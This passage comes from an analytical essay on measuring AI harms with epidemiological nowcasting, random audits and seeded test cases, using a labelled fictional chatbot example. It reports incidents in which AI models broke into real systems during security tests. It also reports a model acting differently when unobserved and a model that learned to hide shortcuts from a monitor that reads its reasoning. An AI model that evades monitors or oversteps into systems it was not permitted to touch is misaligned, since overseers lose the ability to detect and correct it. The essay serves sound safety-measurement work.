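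Selective publication usually makes the estimate too low and can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one company has 10 incidents, searches hard and publishes 8, while another has 40, barely looks and publishes 4. The second company appears to have half as many incidents as the first, although it has four times as many.

A random audit corrects this bias only if the company cannot choose the sample or withhold the result. Anthropic has signed an agreement that comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It gives METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts from outside the period when Anthropic's incidents occurred, and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. But the agreement is for an investigation of known incidents, initially lasting eight weeks, rather than an ongoing random sample.

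### Press attention and searching change the count

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All the tests involved Irregular, which builds such tests for AI developers. The models' task was to attack fictional targets, but the test machines had internet access by mistake.

| Company | Models entered outside systems | Company knew | Public disclosure |
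|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | April to July | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth | January | August | September |
| Meta, one incident | By late July | By late July | 5 August |
| Google, three incidents | May | By late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's dates come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September assessment. Meta's disclosure date comes from CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), which also quotes Irregular as saying it notified all the relevant companies in late July. The table's dates for when Meta's incident happened and when Meta and Google knew are inferences from that statement.

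The public learned of all eight incidents within about seven weeks, although the first had happened in January. A chart by report date would show a sudden outbreak in late summer, while one by event date would start in January and include at least three incidents in May.

Most of the cluster arose because people searched for incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three incidents by the next day. Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Contact tracing produces similar clusters because one diagnosis leads investigators to other infections that may be weeks old.

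Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered an outside system, or about one in 23,500. It missed a batch of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and one of these contained the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases two searches both missed. If the first search finds $n_1$ cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is $n_1 n_2 / m$. Here that is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, and the two searches found four distinct cases between them, which suggests that they missed none. But the formula assumes independent searches, and both relied on AI to find suspicious transcripts in one company's records, so the second could easily have missed an incident that was too subtle for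 the first.

None of the eight incidents happened before 2026, although Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025. Searching does not explain this. Older models may have been less able to carry out such attacks, Irregular may have introduced the faulty tests later, or companies may have run fewer of them before 2026. Eight incidents are too few to decide between these explanations.

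They are also not eight independent pieces of evidence, because they share a tester and a type of error. Similarly, the 855 severe *E. coli* cases in Germany in 2011 were evidence that one batch of food was dangerous, not that food in general had become so. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further and attributes all the disclosures to a single test scenario, which conflicts with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario.

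Incident databases draw on news coverage and can also influence it. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such an article can prompt readers to recognise and report more cases, even if fraud has not increased.

This is another difference of degree, because surges in COVID-19 testing also raised the number of recorded cases. But expanded testing produced more negative results too, which allowed analysts to adjust for it, whereas journalists do not write about the conversations in which nothing went wrong. By publishing its total of 141,006 runs, Anthropic provided the equivalent of negative tests and made it possible to calculate a rate. Neither Sabin nor Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives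 a comparable figure for Google.

While attention to a harm is growing, the recorded trend is too steep, even though the recorded level is still too low. When attention fades, the harm appears to fall. A random audit counters this bias well because it samples the same number of conversations whether or not a harm is in the news. However, it could easily have missed these incidents. They occurred in one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 10,000 runs has about a one in three chance of including at least one.

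### A model release can move $\delta$ in a day

New variants also changed the relation between infections and tests, but they took time to spread. Nicholson and colleagues show that Delta took from late April to early June 2021 to become dominant in England, even though researchers estimated that its reproduction number was about 60% higher than Alpha's. In contrast, a company can replace a chatbot's default model for every user in a day. The new model may behave better or worse, attract different users, and write in a style that the old classifier labels less accurately.

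These changes can move the estimate in the opposite direction from the true value. In the next example, a release halves the share of harmful conversations but also makes the classifier less accurate.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful conversations | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Classifier's false-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.7% |
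| $\delta$ (flagged or not) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Conversations flagged | 0.59% | 0.73% |
| Estimate with the old error rates | 0.10% | 0.26% |

Harm has fallen by half, but the estimate has risen to more than two and a half times its old value. The error could just as well go the other way. If the new model's harmful replies were subtler and false alarms stayed the same, flags could fall even as harm increased.

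Epidemic data contain jumps too, as when England stopped asking for a PCR test after a positive home test, but AI companies cause such jumps far more often. The incidents in Anthropic's assessment involve four models, and the assessment compares them with two newer ones.

An AI company does know when it will release a model, so an analyst can estimate $\delta$ separately before and after the release. The best nowcast of the German *E. coli* outbreak handled a reporting change in a similar way, by building in its date. Gradual or unannounced changes are harder to handle, such as when a company gives a new model to 5% of users first or adjusts a classifier's threshold without telling the analyst.

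A random audit corrects the error if the company draws a fresh sample after each release and stops relying on labels from the old model. The main problem is then precision, because harmful conversations are rare. At a true share of 0.05%, a sample of 10,000 conversations contains about five harmful ones, so the typical error is about 45% of the true share. The estimate is therefore least certain in the days after a release, which is when the company most needs it to judge whether the new model is safe.

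### People and models respond to monitoring

A scammer who loses an account learns something about what the company can detect. He can rephrase his requests, split them between several accounts, or switch to an open-weight model on his own computer. The company then sees fewer flags, but it cannot tell from this whether it has deterred him or only stopped detecting him.

Microbes can also evolve to escape detection. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a strain of chlamydia that two widely used tests could not detect. The strain had an advantage wherever laboratories used those tests, because doctors did not treat the cases that the tests missed. People who misuse AI differ from microbes mainly in how fast they can adapt. The strain depended on a chance mutation and took time to spread, whereas a person can find a new wording in minutes and share it the same day.

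Selection bias in AI signals may differ in kind from that in epidemics, because a developer can accidentally train a model to hide the signal that a monitor reads. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

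A monitor that only reads the reasoning could thus have detected at most 88.8% of shortcuts before the penalty and 63.6% after it. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts in each period, the monitor would find 888 and then 636, an apparent drop of 28% even though the model's behaviour had not changed. This accounts for less than half of the 61% drop. The rest may be a real improvement, or the two figures may count different things. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

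Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, so the monitors judged that no real harm was occurring. The same model also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. There are also signs that models can often recognise tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

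All of these responses tend to make the estimate too low, and stricter monitoring can make the error larger. A random audit corrects part of this error if reviewers check what the model did, such as the code it changed, and not just what it wrote about its actions. This also requires the company to keep the audit results out of training. An audit of the company's logs cannot include scammers who have moved to another system.

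### Many AI harms have no agreed case definition

The 2026 break-ins during AI security tests also show how much a count depends on how an incident is defined. The OECD's automated incident monitor combines cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a single entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026).

| What the analyst counts | Number for Anthropic, Meta and Google |
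|---|---|
| Underlying problems, according to Irregular | 1 |
| Companies whose models were involved | 3 |
| Incidents, as the companies describe them | 8 |
| Test runs in which a model entered an outside system | At least 11 |

Everyone agrees that the models entered systems without permission, and server logs can confirm it. It is much harder to establish whether the incidents were examples of misalignment. According to Xinhua, Google did not consider its model's behaviour misaligned. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure, but reclassified them as misalignment in September, after experiments suggested that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. That change alone would have added three cases to a database of misalignment incidents that month.

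As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD published standard definitions in 2024, but Mengesha and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to compare incident data over time.

Epidemiologists have also argued about definitions. In August 2020 the British government stopped including deaths more than 28 days after a positive test in its headline figure, which lowered the toll by more than 5,000. Some conditions, such as long COVID, still have no confirmatory test. But disputes over who died of COVID-19 started from a laboratory result that showed whether a person had the virus, and there is no equivalent for manipulation, emotional dependence or misalignment. The difference is smaller for harms that leave a physical or digital trace, such as a collision or a break-in.

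A vague definition can make the estimate too high or too low. A random audit does not correct this error, because it uses the same definition. Two teams could draw perfect samples from the same conversations and report rates that differ by a factor of five because one team counts mild flattery as manipulation. Clear written criteria would make their results comparable, though people could still dispute whether the criteria capture the harm that matters.

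### Where AI is easier to measure

When a definition changes, an AI company can apply the new one to its old records. Anthropic found an incident from January by reading transcripts in August. Epidemiologists sometimes retest stored blood samples, but they cannot go back and swab everyone who had a mild infection last winter. Some AI providers' records have gaps, such as where customers' contracts forbid storage, but the remaining logs are far more complete than health records of mild illness.

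Software also makes very large searches practical. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, a simple scan first selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and its model Claude then reviewed those. Such a search can still miss cases, so a company that uses its own model to find that model's failures should check a random sample of what the scan rejected.

Investigators can also replay an incident by running the model again from any point in the transcript, with the same or different evidence. In July, Anthropic reported that its most recent model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and took cautious encouragement from this. When Anthropic replayed the transcript, the model carried on attacking in most of the repeats, so the original run had been lucky. An epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's mild infection to see how often the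 same patient would have become seriously ill.

Repeated tests can also reveal differences between models. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. With 100 runs of each model, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. But Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real internet.

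Observing rare behaviour takes many more runs. Irregular estimates that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident, and about 30,000 runs would have a 95% chance. Irregular typically runs at least several thousand simulations in two or three days, so a test of that size is feasible. By contrast, England's REACT survey sent an average of about 740,000 invitations per round to obtain roughly 130,000 swabs, and it could not repeat the same infection.

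## Building and testing a nowcast for one AI deployment

This section uses a fictional chatbot, and all the figures about it are made up. Its users hold 50 million conversations a week, and the company behind it wants to know how many of these conversations involve the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

### Two weeks of flags and one audit

In the first week, a classifier flags 100,000 conversations. Reviewers also read 20,000 conversations drawn at random from all 50 million and judge 10 of them harmful. That is a rate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.024% to 0.092%. Applied to all 50 million, this rate gives an estimate of about 25,000 harmful conversations, with a 95% interval from 12,000 to 46,000.

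Dividing the 25,000 harmful conversations by the 100,000 flags gives a ratio $r$ of 0.25. The ratio is not the share of flags that are correct, because the 25,000 include harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

At five minutes per conversation, the audit takes nearly 1,700 hours, so the company does not repeat it in the second week. The classifier flags 130,000 conversations that week, and the nowcast is

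$$\hat H = r \times \text{flags} = 0.25 \times 130{,}000 = 32{,}500$$

with an interval from 16,000 to 60,000. The 30% rise is more certain than either total, because an error in $r$ affects both weeks equally.

Now suppose the company updated the model at the start of the second week, and $r$ doubled to 0.5. The true number of harmful conversations is then 65,000, which is twice the nowcast and outside its interval. The classifier still flags 130,000 conversations, so the analyst sees no sign of the error.

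### Why the ratio might double

The ratio could double because the new model is more harmful or because the classifier misses more of the harm. The table assumes the classifier caught 75% of harmful conversations in the first week.

| | First week | Second week, $r$ unchanged | Second week, more harmful model | Second week, classifier misses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 25,000 | 32,500 | 65,000 | 65,000 |
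| Harmful and flagged | 18,750 | 24,375 | 48,750 | 24,375 |
| Harmless but flagged | 81,250 | 105,625 | 81,250 | 105,625 |
| All flags | 100,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| Harmful conversations expected in an audit of 20,000 | 10 | 13 | 26 | 26 |

When the model becomes more harmful, $r$ doubles even though the classifier works as before. The nowcast relies on false alarms growing in proportion to harm. That may happen if more users bring up self-harm, since such conversations produce both harmful replies and false alarms, but not if the model gives more harmful replies in the same kinds of conversations.

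Reviewers could detect the more harmful model by reading 200 flagged conversations, which would take about 17 hours. They would expect to find 75 harmful ones instead of 38. If the classifier had instead started to miss more harmful conversations, this check would not detect the change, because 19% of flagged conversations would still be harmful. Only an audit that includes unflagged conversations can detect it.

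A new random audit would find 26 harmful conversations on average instead of 13. If the analyst treats 20 or more as a warning, she has a 90% chance of noticing the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. These odds are slightly optimistic because the expected 13 is itself estimated from an audit that found only ten cases. Even if the new audit finds exactly 26, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if $r$ had not changed. The new estimate would be 65,000, with an interval from 42,000 to 95,000.

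### What confirmed injuries add

Suppose that one in 1,000 harmful conversations leads to an injury that someone eventually confirms, for example in a lawsuit. A tenth of these confirmations arrive within a month and half within six months.

| Confirmed injuries expected from the second week | After one month | After six months | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 32,500 conversations were harmful | 3 | 16 | 33 |
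| If 65,000 were harmful | 7 | 33 | 65 |

After a month, a count of five would fit either number. After six months the two are fairly easy to tell apart, but by then the company may have replaced the model several times. The injury count therefore comes too late to correct the second week's nowcast, although it can still show that the nowcast was wrong.

They also show whether conversations that reviewers call harmful actually hurt people, which no audit of transcripts can show. If injuries per harmful conversation doubled over a year, the chatbot's bad replies might have become more dangerous, the reviewers' definition might be missing the worst cases, or more victims might have come forward.

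### A procedure for real deployments

The same steps would work for a real chatbot:

1. **Fix the harm and the exposure.** The template from Mengesha and colleagues forces the analyst to name both. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest a test for questions that are too narrow. If many incidents match only part of the definition, for example because they involve adults when the question asks about teenagers, the analyst should consider broadening it.
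2. **Log two dates for every flag, complaint and injury:** when the conversation took place and when the record arrived. The log should also list every model release and every change to the classifier.
3. **Audit at random, on a schedule and after each release.** If the company first gives the new model to 5% of users chosen at random, it can audit both models in the same week. A difference between them then can't be due to the news or the season.
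4. **Keep a dated copy of the data** behind every published estimate, so that later tests use what the analyst had at the time.
5. **Publish an interval and the date of the last audit** with each estimate.
6. **Widen the interval whenever the bias may have moved,** and keep it wide until the next audit.

Last, the analyst decides how much to widen the interval. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor $u$, so that the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by $u$ to the estimate multiplied by $u$. If a release could change $r$ by a factor of 2 in either direction, the analyst can combine that factor with the audit's own by treating them as independent errors on a logarithmic scale. She squares the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined $u$. The second week's interval then runs from 12,000 to 82,000,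 which includes the true 65,000.

Ideally, the factor of 2 would come from audits before and after past releases. A company that has never done such audits has to guess the factor, and should say so when it publishes the interval.

### Scoring the estimates

To score the nowcast, the company can later draw a larger random sample from its stored conversations. In this example, the audit for the second week raises $r$ to 0.5 from the third week on. The naive baseline repeats the result of the last audit.

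| Week | Nowcast | 95% interval | Naive baseline | Later, larger audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,500 | 16,000–60,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 39,000–88,000 | 65,000 | 57,000 |
| 4 | 45,000 | 29,000–66,000 | 65,000 | 48,000 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 23,000–51,000 | 65,000 | 36,000 |
| 6 | 50,000 | 33,000–73,000 | 65,000 | 44,000 |

The nowcast is off by 9,100 conversations on average, compared with 23,000 for the baseline, so the flags are useful. The intervals contain the later figure in four weeks out of five.

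But the only miss came in the week of the release, when the estimate mattered most. If the intervals missed once at each of four releases in a year and in no other week, they would contain the later figure in 48 of 52 weeks, or 92%, which is close enough to 95% to look fine. The company should therefore report coverage separately for the weeks after a release.

Wider intervals contain the true value more often but are less precise. A standard score for 95% intervals adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower is better. In the second week the original interval scores 44,000 + 40 × 5,000 = 244,000, and the wider one scores 70,000. If $r$ had not changed, the original interval would have scored better, with 44,000 against 70,000. Widening after every release improves the average score if $r$ doubles in more than about one release in eight.

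### Would the estimate have moved?

A nowcast that always gives 25,000 will score perfectly as long as harm stays at 25,000. Good scores in months when harm is steady are therefore little evidence that an estimate would rise if harm did.

METR, the independent evaluation organisation, raised this problem in October 2026 about a much less precise estimate, Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described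 their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

These two judgements are compatible. Suppose the tests never raise a false alarm, and a reviewer initially puts the probability of high risk at 10%. A clean result lowers that to about 1% if the tests would detect a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would detect it 30% of the time. In the second case, she can still think the risk is probably low, but the tests contributed little to that belief.

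Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August and attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). However, it found those incidents by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its own, not through routine monitoring. Mowshowitz raises this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* against the company's argument that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly.

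The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to pursue a goal without leaving visible signs. Mowshowitz notes that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Like signals with the same bias, these claims together give less assurance than their number suggests.

A period of public use with no reported major incidents is also some evidence. In its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without weeks of public deployment free of major incidents. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of incidents becomes public. If outsiders hear about one incident in ten and have heard of none, as many as 30 could have occurred, at 95% confidence.

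### Seeded test cases

A more direct check is to plant known cases. Staff mix test conversations that meet the definition of harm into the normal stream, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many the system catches. If it catches 80 of 100, its sensitivity to cases of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Staff must keep the test cases out of the published counts and the classifier's training data.

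Seeding can quickly reveal that a detector has stopped working, which could otherwise be mistaken for an absence of harm because both produce few flags. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. Daily test cases would probably have exposed the gap within days if they had passed through the part of the system that failed.

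The company can also test the whole calculation by adding known harmful conversations to the data. In the fictional example, an analyst could add another 25,000 to a copy of the first week's data. The classifier would catch 18,750 of them, so flags would rise from 100,000 to 118,750. Multiplying the flags by 0.25 would give an estimate of about 29,700 harmful conversations, a rise of 19% when the true number had doubled. This test would have exposed the flaw in the nowcast before any release. Subtracting the usual 81,250 false alarms from the flags and dividing by the 75% sensitivity gives the correct 50,000, if both numbers still hold.

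The main weakness of seeding is that people can only plant harms they have thought of. A classifier may catch every test case and still miss a user who writes in a private code. Testing on known real cases has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again. That result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and the known incidents may be easier to find than the others.

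### Harms too rare to sample

Random audits don't work when a harm is very rare. If it occurs in one of every ten million conversations, the fictional chatbot produces about five cases a week. An audit of 20,000 conversations has a 0.2% chance of including one. Finding none would show only that there are probably fewer than 7,500 cases a week, a limit too far above the true number to be useful.

Reviewers would have to read 30 million randomly chosen conversations to expect to find three cases. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,250 people a full year, and they would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

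Software can do most of the reading. Suppose an AI judge reads all 30 million conversations and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless ones. People then have to read only about 300 false alarms and up to three real cases, which takes roughly 25 hours. But they don't know how many cases the judge missed, and checking a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag would again require tens of millions of human readings. The estimate therefore depends on seeded cases, and on how well the people who wrote them imagined the harm.

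For a harm this rare, the company can still count more common events that come before it, such as the chatbot giving part of a dangerous answer. To estimate the harm from that count, the company needs to know how often those events lead to it, which it can't learn from a handful of cases.

### Who could get the data

An outsider who wants to check a nowcast needs the weekly counts of conversations and flags, the release dates, and the size and results of each audit. None of these identifies a user. To check the audit itself, someone independent must also choose the sample and see at least some of the conversations.

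Governments could ask for the totals. Stein and colleagues list useful data, including usage by sector and region and how often AI applications use tools such as a web browser. They point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. They also warn that voluntary sharing can introduce selection bias because it depends on goodwill. Companies with the fewest problems may well share the most data.

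Companies have so far shared more with METR than with anyone else. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

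Outside access has already made a difference, since Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident while assembling data for METR. Outsiders may also interpret the same data differently. Anthropic reported in August that AI had not yet sped up its research enough to reach a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

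Readers still have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions. The totals behind a nowcast of harmful conversations would reveal much less about how to build a model, although Stein and colleagues note that usage figures can be commercially sensitive.

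Some critics doubt that such evaluators can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. A fixed audit protocol would reduce the problem, because an evaluator who draws the sample herself needs less staff and less judgement, but the company could still end the arrangement.

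Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a different objection, that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. This is a good argument about that risk, but it applies less to a harm that reviewers can recognise in a transcript. An auditor can already check a claim that 0.05% of last week's conversations met a written definition.

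On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", a problem closer to the summer's break-ins than to harmful conversations, so an auditor hired to check them may never see a random sample of chats.

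Such a sample would also raise the privacy objection. In the fictional example, each audit covers one conversation in 2,500. With weekly audits, a user who has ten conversations a week has about a 19% chance that a stranger will read at least one of them within a year. With monthly audits of one week's conversations, the chance falls to about 5%.

Stein and colleagues suggest relying on users who consent to donate their data, or on anonymised analysis. Donation would bring back selection bias, just as letting users opt out would. Removing names helps, but a long conversation about someone's life can still identify them. As a reasonable compromise, the outside auditor could choose the conversations at random, the company's own reviewers could label them, and the auditor could recheck a few hundred on the company's premises. The auditor would need to recheck some that the reviewers labelled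 harmless, because otherwise the company could lower its estimate by overlooking harm.
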